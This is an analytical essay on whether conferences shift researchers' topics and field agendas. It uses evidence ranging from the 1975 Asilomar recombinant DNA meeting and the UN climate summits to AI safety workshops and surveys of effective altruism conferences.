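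During and after the First World War, the Allied countries kept scientists apart for years by barring those from the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary, from international conferences. According to Minondo's survey of earlier work, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) found that citations between the two camps fell. But scientists on each side also lost access to the other's journals, so some of the fall must come from papers they could not read. Missing a single conference today would not cut off access to journals. The fall also does not show that scientists changed topics, though some may have done so when they could no longer follow research abroad.

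### How much topics change anyway

Scientists often change topics, with or without a particular meeting. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They studied how these scientists' work changed during the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and replaced much of the older, statistical approach to machine learning. On average, a scientist's papers in a given year scored 41 out of 100 for similarity to that scientist's earlier papers at these conferences. The score comes from a language model, so it does not mean that 59% of the work was new. But nearly 60% of the yearly scores after 2012 fell between 25 and 50, so it was normal for researchers to move somewhat away from their earlier work.

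Bao and colleagues also found that, after 2013, scientists who stayed closer to their earlier work had less-cited papers. A similarity score 10 points higher went with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference in the same year. This gap was close to zero until 2015 and had grown to about 2.8 points by 2022. Topics that were losing popularity account for only about a fifth of the gap.

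Bao and colleagues call the lower citation rank of scientists who kept to their earlier work the "rigidity penalty". The penalty is fairly small, and these scientists also published more, with about 0.28 more papers a year for every ten extra points of similarity to their earlier work. When Bao and colleagues multiplied each scientist's number of papers by their citation rank, the product rose with similarity, so persistent scientists did better by that measure. These are only associations. Among 926 pairs of scientists with similar records before 2013, the more persistent scientist in each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year, and their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The study counts only papers at these two conferences, and many scientists stopped publishing there.

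These changes make it easy to overestimate the effect of a meeting. Researchers usually date the start of the deep learning boom to AlexNet, an image-recognition network presented at NeurIPS in December 2012. Comparing attendees' topics before the conference with their topics over the following decade would probably show a large change. But machine learning researchers who missed the conference could read the paper, and they lived through the same boom.

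People may also go to a conference because they have already changed direction. The language researchers in Jurgens's study published a growing share of their work at general machine learning conferences. More than half of this increase came from sending papers on the same topics to different conferences, but the rest accompanied changes in what they studied. If such researchers went to a machine learning conference and later published on its topics, the conference may not have influenced the change.

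In Bao and colleagues' data, the most productive scientists and those in large or long-standing teams changed their research least. For each extra paper a scientist had published the year before, the similarity score was three to four points higher. The effect of a meeting may therefore depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. Well-known speakers with established teams are probably the hardest to influence, and a study of a meeting full of them would be weak evidence of how the same meeting might affect a new PhD student.

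### From nearby ideas to small changes

There is no direct test, but the results on talks can support a rough prediction that a typical conference changes an attendee's direction only slightly. This assumes that a meeting changes what people work on mainly through the research they hear about there. That is probably true of most talks, but an attendee could also change direction because a funder announces a new programme over dinner, which would not appear in data on who cites which talk.

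The argument then relies on Teplitskiy and colleagues' finding that talks mostly increased citations of papers close to the listener's own earlier work. This is good evidence about citations, at least within computer science, but weaker evidence about research direction, because a listener who takes up something quite different may never cite the talk. Lane and colleagues' evidence, though weak, also favoured moderate overlap over a close match.

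Finally, the argument assumes that taking up a nearby idea barely changes a person's mix of topics. For a single meeting, this follows mostly from arithmetic. If Ruth moves five points of her work from resistance to implants, her similarity score stays above 0.99. But if she made the same shift every year, after six years she would have the same mix as in the worked example. Someone who goes to the same meeting every year may therefore change their mix of topics a lot, even if no single meeting has a noticeable effect.

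If these assumptions hold, one meeting has a small average effect on what attendees work on, but a few of them may still change a great deal. Suppose 400 people attend a meeting and two of them, after a chance conversation, move half of their work to a distant subject. Those two changes add only a quarter of a percentage point to the average across all attendees (2 × 50 ÷ 400), which a study of one meeting would almost certainly miss. Yet they could matter more to science than the small adjustments of the other 398. Defenders of conferences who mention Watson's trip to Naples make this kind of argument.

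There is some evidence that chance encounters lead people to things they would not have looked for. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) studies libraries that moved journals to different shelves after cataloguing rules changed in the early 1980s. Scientists became one to five percentage points more likely to cite journals they had never used before if those journals now stood near ones they read. They did not change how often they cited journals they already knew. This effect may not carry over to conferences, because a library user can walk past the same shelf every week for years. The newly cited journals may also have been close to the scientists' own fields.

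The judges' course is better evidence that people can take up ideas from a distant field, since economics was new to most of them, but it took two weeks of teaching. Bao and colleagues also found that, after 2012, scientists were most likely to write papers in the top 5% or 10% by citations when they had moved furthest from their earlier work. This fits the idea that large changes have the largest consequences. But the scientists who moved furthest may have been those whose skills best suited deep learning, as Bao and colleagues point out, so others might not have gained as much from the same move.

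None of this shows that rare, distant encounters at conferences are valuable on balance. People remember and retell the conversations that started a new career, but rarely those that led nowhere or led a scientist to spend three years on an unfamiliar subject and then give up. To find out, researchers would have to count large changes of direction among everyone who attended, including the failures, and compare the number with that among similar people who did not attend. If a meeting of 400 people produced two such changes and the comparison group had one, the difference could easily be chance, so researchers would need to combine data from dozens of meetings.

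## Changes in the agenda of a whole field

A meeting can change a field's agenda without changing any attendee's research direction. Suppose 1,000 researchers study bacterial infections, 5% of them work on implants, and each year 60 people leave the field and 60 newcomers join. A meeting convinces a funder that implants deserve more attention, and half of all newcomers then work on them because that is where the doctoral places are. Nobody already in the field changes topic. If everyone who leaves is from the original thousand, then after ten years 300 of the 600 newcomers work on implants, along with 20 of the 400 original researchers who remain. The share of the field working on implants has risen from 5% to 32%. Funding newcomers also means that established scientists like Ruth don't have to learn new methods.

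A field's agenda also includes its norms and its judgements about which work is respectable. After a meeting, journal reviewers might start to require a particular safety check, or stop rejecting papers on implants as too applied. Either change would affect many papers without changing what any author studies.

Many people can also change topic without changing the field's agenda, if their moves cancel out. If thirty attendees moved to implants but no funder opened a programme and no department advertised a post, the move might have no lasting effect, because their students would have to find work on something else.

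The effects of conferences are harder to study on a field's agenda than on individual people. Campos and colleagues could compare thousands of participants in the cancelled political science meeting with thousands of others, but a field has only one agenda, so researchers can make only a single before-and-after comparison. Most research on agendas therefore consists of case studies.

### What a meeting could do

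Suppose fifty researchers each privately think implants matter, but each will work on them only if at least twenty others do, because otherwise there would be nobody to review the papers. If they all believe their colleagues are indifferent, none will start. A preprint arguing for implants may persuade all fifty without any of them learning that the others agree. A show of hands in a packed hall lets them all learn this at once and see that the others have learned it too. This is common knowledge, and creating it is probably what meetings do best. But if only six hands go up, people who had hoped for more may give up on the subject.

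A shared statement extends this knowledge to people who were not in the hall, and gives editors and funders something to cite. A meeting can also introduce funders to people they might pay, or give scattered projects a common name, so that a student can apply for a post in the subject and a journal can devote an issue to it. But people can sign an open letter without meeting, and a funder can read a report instead of attending. Evidence that a meeting changed an agenda therefore has to show that one of these things happened there and that it was unlikely to have happened soon by another route.

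### Field-configuring events

Organisation researchers, who study how industries and professions take shape, have a name for meetings that do this. Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, define field-configuring events as temporary social organisations, such as conferences, trade shows and award ceremonies, that "encapsulate and shape the development of professions, technologies, markets, and industries". They list six characteristics. Such an event

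- brings people from different professions, organisations and places to one location
- lasts between a few hours and a few days
- leaves room for unplanned conversation in person
- includes some ceremony or drama
- lets people exchange information and work out together what it means
- gives them contacts and a reputation that they can use elsewhere.

Ruth's meeting on microbes has all six, as does almost any conference with an opening speech and a dinner, so the list does not separate the meetings that shaped a field from the ones that didn't. Using the word "shape" in the definition also assumes what a study would have to show. Lampel and Meyer do accept that events often fail to achieve their organisers' aims, and that an event can redirect a field even if nobody meant it to be important.

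They also distinguish between strong and weak mandates. An event has a strong mandate if the important people in a field give it formal authority or if, like the annual meeting of the American Bar Association, it has no serious rival. An event with a weak mandate is mainly a place to meet, and any influence it has comes from what small groups do afterwards. They expect events in young fields to set standards and vocabulary, and events in mature fields mostly to reinforce what people already believe. If they are right, a meeting could lose much of its influence as its field matures.

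Raghu Garud's study of cochlear implants, which electrically stimulate the hearing nerve of deaf people, shows why mandates matter. One camp backed a device with a single electrode and the other a device with several. Garud attended the 1985 meeting of the American Academy of Otolaryngology, for ear, nose and throat doctors, and the 1987 meeting of the American Speech Language and Hearing Association. By Lampel and Meyer's account, a bitter dispute broke out at both. It ended at a third conference, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, held to set a standard. Garud concludes that fights at conferences can change the direction in which a technology develops.

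The sequence fits the idea that authority settles arguments, since the two earlier meetings brought the same camps together without ending the quarrel. But the agency might have settled it just as well with a committee report. Devices with several electrodes have since become standard. They generally help patients understand speech better, so they would probably have become standard without the conference, though it may have determined how quickly that happened.

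Another study in the same collection describes a conference that changed which group foundations supported. From 1998, Rob Stuart, a fellow at the Rockefeller Family Fund, convened meetings to win the support of large foundations for a loose network of consultants who helped charities with their computers. He planned to launch a national strategy at a three-day conference in Kykuit, New York. According to Paul-Brian McInerney's history of the movement, the foundation officers there instead withdrew their support from Stuart and gave it to NPower, an organisation with ties to Microsoft. The conference failed to achieve its organiser's aims, but it may have changed the field more than a successful launch would have. It would help to know whether the officers had decided before they arrived.

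The evidence on names is also mixed. Lampel and Meyer cite a study, co-written by Meyer, in which the first investment conference on nanotechnology turned a scientific technology into a recognised commercial sector. Granqvist and Laurila followed the American nanotechnology field from 1986 to 2005 and give much more credit to popular movements outside science, whose stories made people receptive to the idea. Scientists who then adopted the popular concept also made themselves more vulnerable to outside intervention. A history that began at the investment conference would leave out the earlier work that made the word "nanotechnology" attractive to investors.

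Lampel and Meyer recognise this problem and describe such events as both products and drivers of a field. People organise a meeting on a subject when interest in it is already rising, so the agenda would often have moved in the same direction without the meeting. This is the same selection effect as before, applied to whole meetings.

### Thirty years of climate summits

The United Nations climate summits suggest that publicity, repetition and the presence of powerful people are not enough to change a field. Governments have met nearly every year since 1995 to negotiate under the climate treaty they adopted in 1992. In *Moving Deckchairs Around the Titanic*, Schüßler, Rüling and Wittneben (2013) examined why these meetings had not brought about the change their supporters wanted. They conducted 28 interviews at two rounds of talks in 2008 and 2009 and 11 more with experts afterwards, observed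 13 climate policy events, and coded all 204 issues of a bulletin that reported on the first 17 summits.

Schüßler and colleagues started from the work of the organisation researchers Hardy and Maguire, who argue that a conference can bring about change because it is both open and bounded. It is open because it mixes people who do not normally meet, and bounded because it takes place at a fixed time and then ends. They found that the climate summits became less open and less bounded after the Kyoto Protocol, the first agreement with binding emission targets, came into force in 2005. The summits drew more people and covered more issues, until no one could follow everything under negotiation.

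The two conditions also interfered with each other. At high-stakes summits such as Kyoto and Copenhagen, delegates felt the deadline more, but the different groups mixed less. One observer welcomed the minor 2008 summit in Poznań because people were more relaxed and more open to the observer's issues. For Copenhagen in 2009, organisers tried to create urgency. They called the meeting a "summit", an advertising campaign promoted it as "Hopenhagen", and the UN added a second layer of high-level preparatory talks. Schüßler and colleagues think these efforts made matters worse. Technical negotiators felt cut off from the political ones, rumours spread of a parallel process, and so many people came that the logistics broke down.

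*On melting summits* (2014), the published version of the study, concludes that the summits came to maintain the field instead of changing it. Many participants found attending useful for their own purposes, but their activities there had little connection to the institutions at the centre of the negotiations. A large, busy annual meeting can therefore be a sign that a field has settled into a routine.

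This is a useful corrective, but it has the same weakness as the success stories. Schüßler and colleagues compare the summits with what people hoped for, when they should compare them with what would have happened without them. Climate policy might have been weaker still. They also describe climate change rising on national and international agendas over the same period, so the agenda may have changed even though policy lagged behind.

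Later summits only partly fit the account by Schüßler and colleagues. Governments adopted a new agreement in Paris in 2015, although the subject had hardly become simpler. Schüßler and colleagues had wondered in 2013 whether a recent streamlining of the talks would help, so they could explain this result. But testing that explanation would require measuring how complex the talks are before knowing how they end.

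The November 2026 summit in Antalya looks more like Copenhagen. According to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, a record 124,611 people registered for the official zone and governments adopted 46 decisions but could not agree on an overall declaration. Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, reports that Russia and a group of Arab countries opposed any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels, while European and island states rejected a text without one. A declaration needs consensus, so conflicting interests are enough to explain the failure, however well the organisers ran the meeting. Scientists do not need unanimity to start working on a new question, so the summits are a poor guide to how often scientific conferences fail.

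### The 1975 Asilomar conference

The usual example of a scientific meeting that worked is the February 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California. Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists hoped to use it to make drugs such as insulin, but feared accidentally creating bacteria that could infect laboratory workers or the public. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* gives the standard story, in which the participants agreed on safety protocols that are still in force in the United States and influenced regulation worldwide.

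The debate had begun at earlier meetings. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, lectured on his work with a monkey tumour virus at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and about eighty people stayed up until midnight drinking beer and arguing over the hazards of genetic engineering. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how participants in a Gordon conference in June 1973, one of the series that Chai and Freeman studied, decided to take their worries to the public.

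In July 1974 Berg and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which included James Watson of the Naples story, published a letter in three journals. According to *Trust in Science*, they asked scientists to pause two kinds of experiment. One would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to such self-copying DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* adds that they advised caution about linking other animal DNA to plasmids and called for a meeting on the risks.

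The moratorium was thus seven months old when the Asilomar meeting opened. Scientists had brought it about by letter, and they had also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. That committee first met immediately after Asilomar, so the NIH must have agreed to act beforehand.

At Asilomar, the participants worked from three groups' preliminary assessments, which covered plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of more complex organisms. They refined the ban and partly lifted it. California Curated's *Genetic Guardians* describes a consensus that most experiments could go ahead safely if scientists matched the containment to the hazard. Fear prompted the meeting, but Alexander Capron, a lawyer who was there, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited by the prospect of doing the research. The NIH committee then spent a year on guidelines, which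 the agency published in July 1976.

Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the four-day meeting in California. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting "near-mythic" and argues that its legacy lies in the approach to self-regulation it crystallised, not in its specific rules. On this view, it was influential mainly because it persuaded people that scientists could govern themselves. Other historians look further back. The account of the Sicilian summer school places the start of the debate in European circles, well before the events Americans usually cite, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that newspapers and magazines were already discussing genetic engineering widely in the early 1970s. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH soon after the conference, remembered it as exciting and confusing, and titled his account of it *Asilomar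 and Recombinant DNA: The End of the Beginning* (1991).

### Process tracing

When historians study one conference with no comparison group, they rely on what political scientists call process tracing. They divide a causal claim into steps, work out which documents or sequences of events they should find if each step happened, and look for them. They also look for evidence that should not exist if the claim is true. Conferences suit this method because they leave many records. Lampel and Meyer list programmes, attendance lists, sponsors and recorded talks among those that researchers can use.

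Some evidence is nearly certain to exist if a claim is true. If a meeting changed a funder's mind, the new programme must have come after the meeting. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a claim has to jump through the hoop to survive but doesn't win anything by doing so. Other evidence is rare, but would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a memo from the funder's director saying that she had opposed the programme until she heard a particular session. That is a smoking gun. The difference follows from the rule for updating odds:

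Odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a claim starts at even odds (all the numbers here are invented). A hoop-test fact turns up 95% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Finding it multiplies the odds by 1.6 and raises the probability from 50% to about 61%. Failing to find it multiplies the odds by 0.125 (5% ÷ 40%) and lowers the probability to 11%. If a smoking gun turns up 20% of the time when the claim is true and 1% when it is false, finding it raises the probability from 50% to 95%, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to about 45%.

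Several different claims hide in the statement that Asilomar changed biology, and they do not all do equally well.

| Claim | What we should find if it is true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It made biologists take the hazards seriously | Little organised concern before February 1975 | Public warnings from 1973 and a moratorium in 1974 |
| It ended the moratorium | Scientists ease the restrictions at the meeting | Participants partly lifted the ban there |
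| It shaped the government's rules | The guidelines follow a scheme that participants worked out at the meeting | The NIH adopted the meeting's framework, but the working groups may have devised it beforehand |
| It prevented a public backlash | Little political pressure afterwards | Congress and local governments argued over regulation for years |

The first claim fails its hoop test. The organisers had already called for Asilomar in 1974, so the prospect of the meeting may have helped scientists accept a pause by assuring them that it would be short. But that would not explain the concern in 1971 and 1973.

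The second claim is the strongest. Scientists were waiting for the meeting to decide, which gave it an unusually strong mandate. Without the meeting, the NIH committee would presumably have had to settle the terms itself, and the pause might have lasted until the committee's guidelines came out.

To test the third claim, a historian could compare the working groups' papers, the conference statement and successive drafts of the guidelines. If the working papers already contain the complete scheme for matching containment to hazard, much of the credit belongs to the small groups that prepared them. If the scheme appears in the statement but not in the working papers, that would be nearly conclusive evidence of the conference's influence.

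The fourth claim is popular but looks weak. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says Congress passed no law because its members disagreed over how far to regulate. But some members held back because they trusted scientists to regulate their own work, and Asilomar may have encouraged that trust. If those members cited the conference as their reason in speeches or letters, that would support the narrower claim that it helped to prevent a federal law.

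Process tracing depends on documents from the time, because people's memories adjust to how things turned out. Amalya Oliver and Kathleen Montgomery used a verbatim transcript of a one-day congress in 1944, where Jewish lawyers met to plan a legal system for a state that did not yet exist. They mapped which ideas the lawyers shared and concluded that the congress was a turning point for Israeli justice. A transcript is much better evidence of what people thought in the room than an interview thirty years later, but historians still need later documents to show that the agreement lasted and that officials acted on it.

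### Choosing cases for their fame

A history of Asilomar, however accurate, covers only one meeting, and people chose to write about that meeting because of what came next. Schüßler and colleagues noticed that organisation researchers had also mostly studied events that succeeded.

Suppose, as an invented example, that scientists hold 300 meetings over some decades to redirect their fields, and that in 12 cases the agenda moves as they hoped within five years. Suppose it also moves in 9 of 300 similar subjects on which nobody holds a meeting. The agenda then moves in 4% of cases with a meeting and 3% without, a difference that could easily be chance. But someone who reads only the histories of the 12 will find a meeting followed by change every time. They may also find that most of the 12 had a remote venue, a famous chair and a closing statement, and recommend all three to the next organiser,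 although the other 288 meetings may have had them just as often.

A meeting's fame also depends on events unrelated to it. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than many people had feared and became the basis of a large industry. If a laboratory accident in 1978 had caused an epidemic, historians might now describe Asilomar as the meeting where scientists persuaded themselves to drop a sensible ban, even though the participants would have said and decided the same things.

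A famous case can show that a mechanism is possible, and process tracing can show which parts of the story are wrong. But famous cases can't show how often meetings work or which features make them work. To find that out, researchers would have to list meetings before knowing their outcomes, for instance using a funder's conference grants from a given decade, and then trace them all, including the forgotten ones.

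A conference's fame can also influence later scientists. When biologists began to worry about editing human embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they followed much the same steps as biologists had in the 1970s. *Trust in Science* describes how they began with informal discussions, published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then held a larger conference. Some of them may have been copying Asilomar. If so, its reputation as a success influenced them, whether or not that reputation was deserved.

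## AI safety meetings said to have shifted the field

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have also borrowed from the 1975 meeting. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre at Asilomar. It wanted to encourage AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend.

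AI safety was a tiny field in 2015 and is far larger now. Almost any meeting held in these years was followed by growth, so growth can't show which meetings mattered. The four cases below also lack comparison groups, so the evidence has to come from documents that show who decided what, and when.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

The institute held an earlier meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the meeting's goal as finding research directions that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. The organisers kept journalists out, and participants could not share one another's talks or remarks without permission.

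*Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2015, described the meeting as a "landmark conference" and predicted "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) also called it a landmark. Neither source is independent. LessWrong's members had been discussing the dangers of AI for years, and Jaan Tallinn helped to found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute.

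The meeting left better records than most. Its organisers published slides, an open letter, a list of research priorities and, in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*, biographies of the participants. According to the LessWrong post, the participants included Elon Musk, the philosopher Margaret Boden and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The post also listed the writer Sam Harris, but a reader couldn't find him on the published list. Either the post or the list was wrong within weeks of the event, which is a reason to check any attendance list against a second source.

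The best evidence that the meeting had an effect is the funding that followed. Ten days later, Musk, who had attended, announced a gift of $10 million to the institute for AI safety research, at a time when few funders supported such work. In July the institute awarded its first grants, about $7 million for 37 projects.

But Musk was already worried in 2014. He recommended *Superintelligence*, Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book on the dangers of machines much cleverer than people, on Twitter that August and said that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon. The claim that the Puerto Rico meeting persuaded him of the risk therefore fails its hoop test. Even the LessWrong post's phrase "another extraordinary year" implies that concern had already spread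 in 2014.

More narrowly, the meeting may still have given Musk, a worried donor, somewhere to send his money, a list of projects to spend it on, and evidence that respected researchers would accept it. Checking the letters between Musk and the institute would be one way to test this. If he had already promised the money in December, the meeting was only an occasion to announce it. If the sum first came up in San Juan, the case that the meeting mattered would be strong, though he might still have funded similar research a year later without it.

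The letter is weaker evidence. According to a participant's record posted by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, the letter circulated at the conference. Thousands of people who had not been there signed it afterwards. The text could have reached them by email, but the names of well-known researchers at the top probably mattered, and the meeting may have made those signatures easier to collect.

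### Asilomar, 2017

The organisers make the boldest claim for the second meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* calls the 23 principles that participants adopted "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". More than 100 people attended, and the Future of Humanity Institute gives the dates as 3 to 8 January. The principles, the names of the people who signed them and videos of the talks survive.

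Before the Asilomar meeting, the organisers collected proposals from existing reports on AI and asked participants to comment on a draft list of principles. Small groups revised the list at the meeting, and the final version kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The meeting selected and reworded ideas already in print, and showed that a group of prominent people agreed on them.

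Public interest in AI was also rising fast. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, the White House published a report on the future of AI, and several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to discuss the responsible use of AI. Some of the research presented at the meeting had also begun before it. The Future of Humanity Institute reports that Owain Evans presented a recent paper on how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, even when they are ignorant or inconsistent. The Asilomar meeting can't have prompted that paper, although the talk may have helped spread its ideas.

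The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatures. They show support for the text, but not whether the signatories did anything differently. Anybody could sign online, and many presumably agreed with the principles before they read them.

The California legislature's 2018 resolution is better evidence, because it endorsed the principles by name. The resolution isn't binding, but it shows that politicians took up the text. Other bodies published their own principles over the next few years, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2019. To show that Asilomar was "formative" for these, a historian would need drafts or minutes in which the writers used the Asilomar principles. Similar wording would not be enough, because the writers could all have drawn on the same earlier reports.

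### The Alignment Workshops, since 2023

The third case is a series of two-day workshops. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first, according to *Alignment Workshop Talks*. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* reports that 80 leading machine learning researchers attended it on 27 and 28 February 2023. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, now runs the series.

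*Alignment Workshop*, FAR.AI's page on its events, carries an endorsement from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award. He writes that the events "support coordinated global action on AI safety research". This is a modest claim, because a meeting can support action that would have happened without it. Bengio gave the keynote at the New Orleans workshop, so he is not an independent judge of the series.

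Attendance has grown. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) gives 149 participants for New Orleans in December 2023, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* gives 129, and *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) gives 160 for Santa Cruz in October 2024. Adam Gleave reports more than 300 for San Diego in December 2025 in *AI in 2025*, and *London Alignment Workshop 2026* gives more than 200 for March 2026.

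These numbers would look much the same if the workshops had no effect. Gleave, who gave the opening remarks in San Diego, points out that the first workshop took place "just months after ChatGPT's release". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, showing millions of people what a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from vast amounts of writing, could do. Two weeks after the first workshop, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. A week later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. If one of the 80 participants began working on alignment that summer, the two-day workshop in San Francisco was only one of many possible reasons.

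The workshops in New Orleans and San Diego took place just before NeurIPS, so many participants would have been in the same city that week anyway and could have met without them. The effect of each workshop is what its two days added to a week at NeurIPS, which is probably less than the difference between attending a workshop and staying at home.

AI safety meetings also select participants differently from large conventions. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim (2026) describes attending the London workshop as a newcomer who had already entered the field through a fellowship in Cambridge, and finding the bar for admission higher than expected. One person's account can't show what is typical. But if a workshop mostly admits people who have already chosen AI safety, a list of participants who now work on it is weak evidence of the workshop's effect.

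The first workshop is more interesting in this respect, because its guests were leading machine learning researchers and some of them may not have worked on alignment before. Bao and colleagues' data suggest that researchers like these are also hard to move to a new research direction. A professor might leave San Francisco with the same research programme but give a new student an alignment project, and the effect would then appear in the student's papers, not in the professor's earlier line of work. The organisers published recordings and transcripts of the talks, including the questions and arguments that interrupted them, so a historian can at least see what participants doubted at the time.

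Newer meetings are also hard to judge. *Past Events* lists a San Francisco workshop in May 2026 on verifying how companies develop AI, which aimed to "spark concrete collaborations". Researchers could eventually use the methods of Campos and colleagues to test whether it did, but it is too early to tell.

### Singapore, April 2025

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article from the Singapore side on the OECD's AI policy site, calls the result of the fourth meeting a "significant international milestone". At that meeting, on 26 April 2025, more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a public research body, presented the outcome on 8 May in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), so here too the claim comes from the host.

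The Singapore Conference on AI (2025) published its participant list and programme, and the consensus names its authors, Bengio and 87 others (2025), who released a final report in June. These records show who agreed and what they agreed on. One day of discussion became an agreed text in only twelve days, so the organisers had probably drafted much of it before anyone arrived.

The consensus document also builds on the International AI Safety Report, according to FAR.AI's summary, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio chaired that report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, which came out three months before the meeting. A historian could compare the report with the consensus and mark every priority that appears only in the consensus. Drafts from before and after 26 April would then show which of those additions came out of the discussion.

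Meanwhile, language models had become better at reasoning and at carrying out tasks on their own, and governments had been meeting about the risks since a summit in Britain in November 2023. Several countries had founded safety institutes like Singapore's. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, was also held in Singapore that week. Even without the exchange, some of its participants would have been in the city, and their governments would have been looking for research priorities.

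Perhaps the meeting's own contribution was to create common knowledge across 11 countries about which problems deserve funding. The claim also requires that somebody acted on this. A research funder's call for proposals that cited the consensus as its reason would be close to conclusive evidence. The Singapore institute calls the consensus a "living document" that remains open to comment, so anyone checking its influence should keep dated copies. Otherwise, a priority added in 2027, after funders have already adopted it, could look like a successful prediction from 2025.

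### What organisers ask attendees

Workshop hosts publish attendance figures and endorsements, but searches up to October 2026 found no survey of what participants did afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from effective altruism, a movement of people trying to find the most effective ways to do good. Reducing the risks of AI is one of its main causes, and some AI safety researchers entered the field through it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's EA Global conferences and supports smaller regional ones called EAGx.

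CEA mainly counts new connections, meaning people an attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour. *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) reports more than 155,000 connections among over 18,000 attendees since 2018, or between eight and nine each. Attendees also rated the conferences as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. Both numbers come from people who chose to attend and who, having just spent a weekend there, have a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

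For *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (2023), Ollie Base surveyed people three to eight months after five EAGx conferences (3,568 attendees) and seven small retreats (129 attendees). About 500 replied, roughly one in seven. By comparison, 74% of in-person attendees responded when CEA surveyed them soon after its 2021 London conference. People who got a job through an event may be more likely to answer a survey about it months later, and if so, the follow-up overstates the typical benefit.

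The average attendee reported 7.1 connections at the conferences and 6.8 at the retreats. A typical retreat had only about 18 people, so the average participant must have counted well over a third of the others as connections. The average was 3.7 at the online conference, about half the 7.8 at the in-person ones. This is consistent with the Scialog evidence that online meetings are worse at producing connections outside assigned groups.

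Base then reduced the totals to allow for what he calls the counterfactual. For the conferences he took off about 16%, his estimate of the value that would have existed without CEA's support, for example because another funder had paid. This adjustment is sensible for a funder, but it doesn't account for useful connections that attendees would have made anyway. If someone made seven connections at a conference but would have made four of them through a local group or an online forum, Base's connection totals would still count all seven.

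When he scored attendees' stories, he did ask how likely they thought each outcome would have been without the event, and he reduced the score accordingly. Before this reduction, starting a project in one of the movement's cause areas earned 50 points, getting a job or a full-time grant 20, and meeting an inspiring person 1. One respondent credited a conference in Singapore with funding for independent alignment research and with the courage to apply to a training programme for alignment researchers, which then accepted them. This is the kind of change people hope for from a meeting, but the only evidence that the conference caused it is the respondent's guess about what would have happened otherwise.

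The three highest-scoring stories at each event made up between 20% and 55% of its total score. Base warns that this is partly a result of his scoring, which counts one new project as much as fifty inspiring conversations. Still, the result fits the idea that meetings mostly make small differences and occasionally change a career. In the *CEA Community Events Retrospective*, Base also found that learning about careers and causes was probably more valuable than making connections, but that people could probably have learned the same things elsewhere, such as online.

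### A survey with a comparison group

Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped to organise EAGxAustralia in September 2023, asked people accepted to the conference about their attitudes and behaviour before it started and again six months later. They put the same questions to people who were on the movement's mailing list or had other links to it but did not attend. None of the questions mentioned the conference, so respondents had less reason to give answers that favoured it.

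Fodor and Tidmarsh compared 38 attendees with 40 non-attendees and found no significant difference in how the two groups changed on 19 of 20 numerical measures, including how high a priority the movement should give to AI risk. The exception was donations, which fell by an average of $1,263 among non-attendees and rose by $43 among attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed most of this difference to a flaw in their question. Some Australians give once a year, around the end of the tax year in June, so a September survey would record a gift that a March survey would miss.

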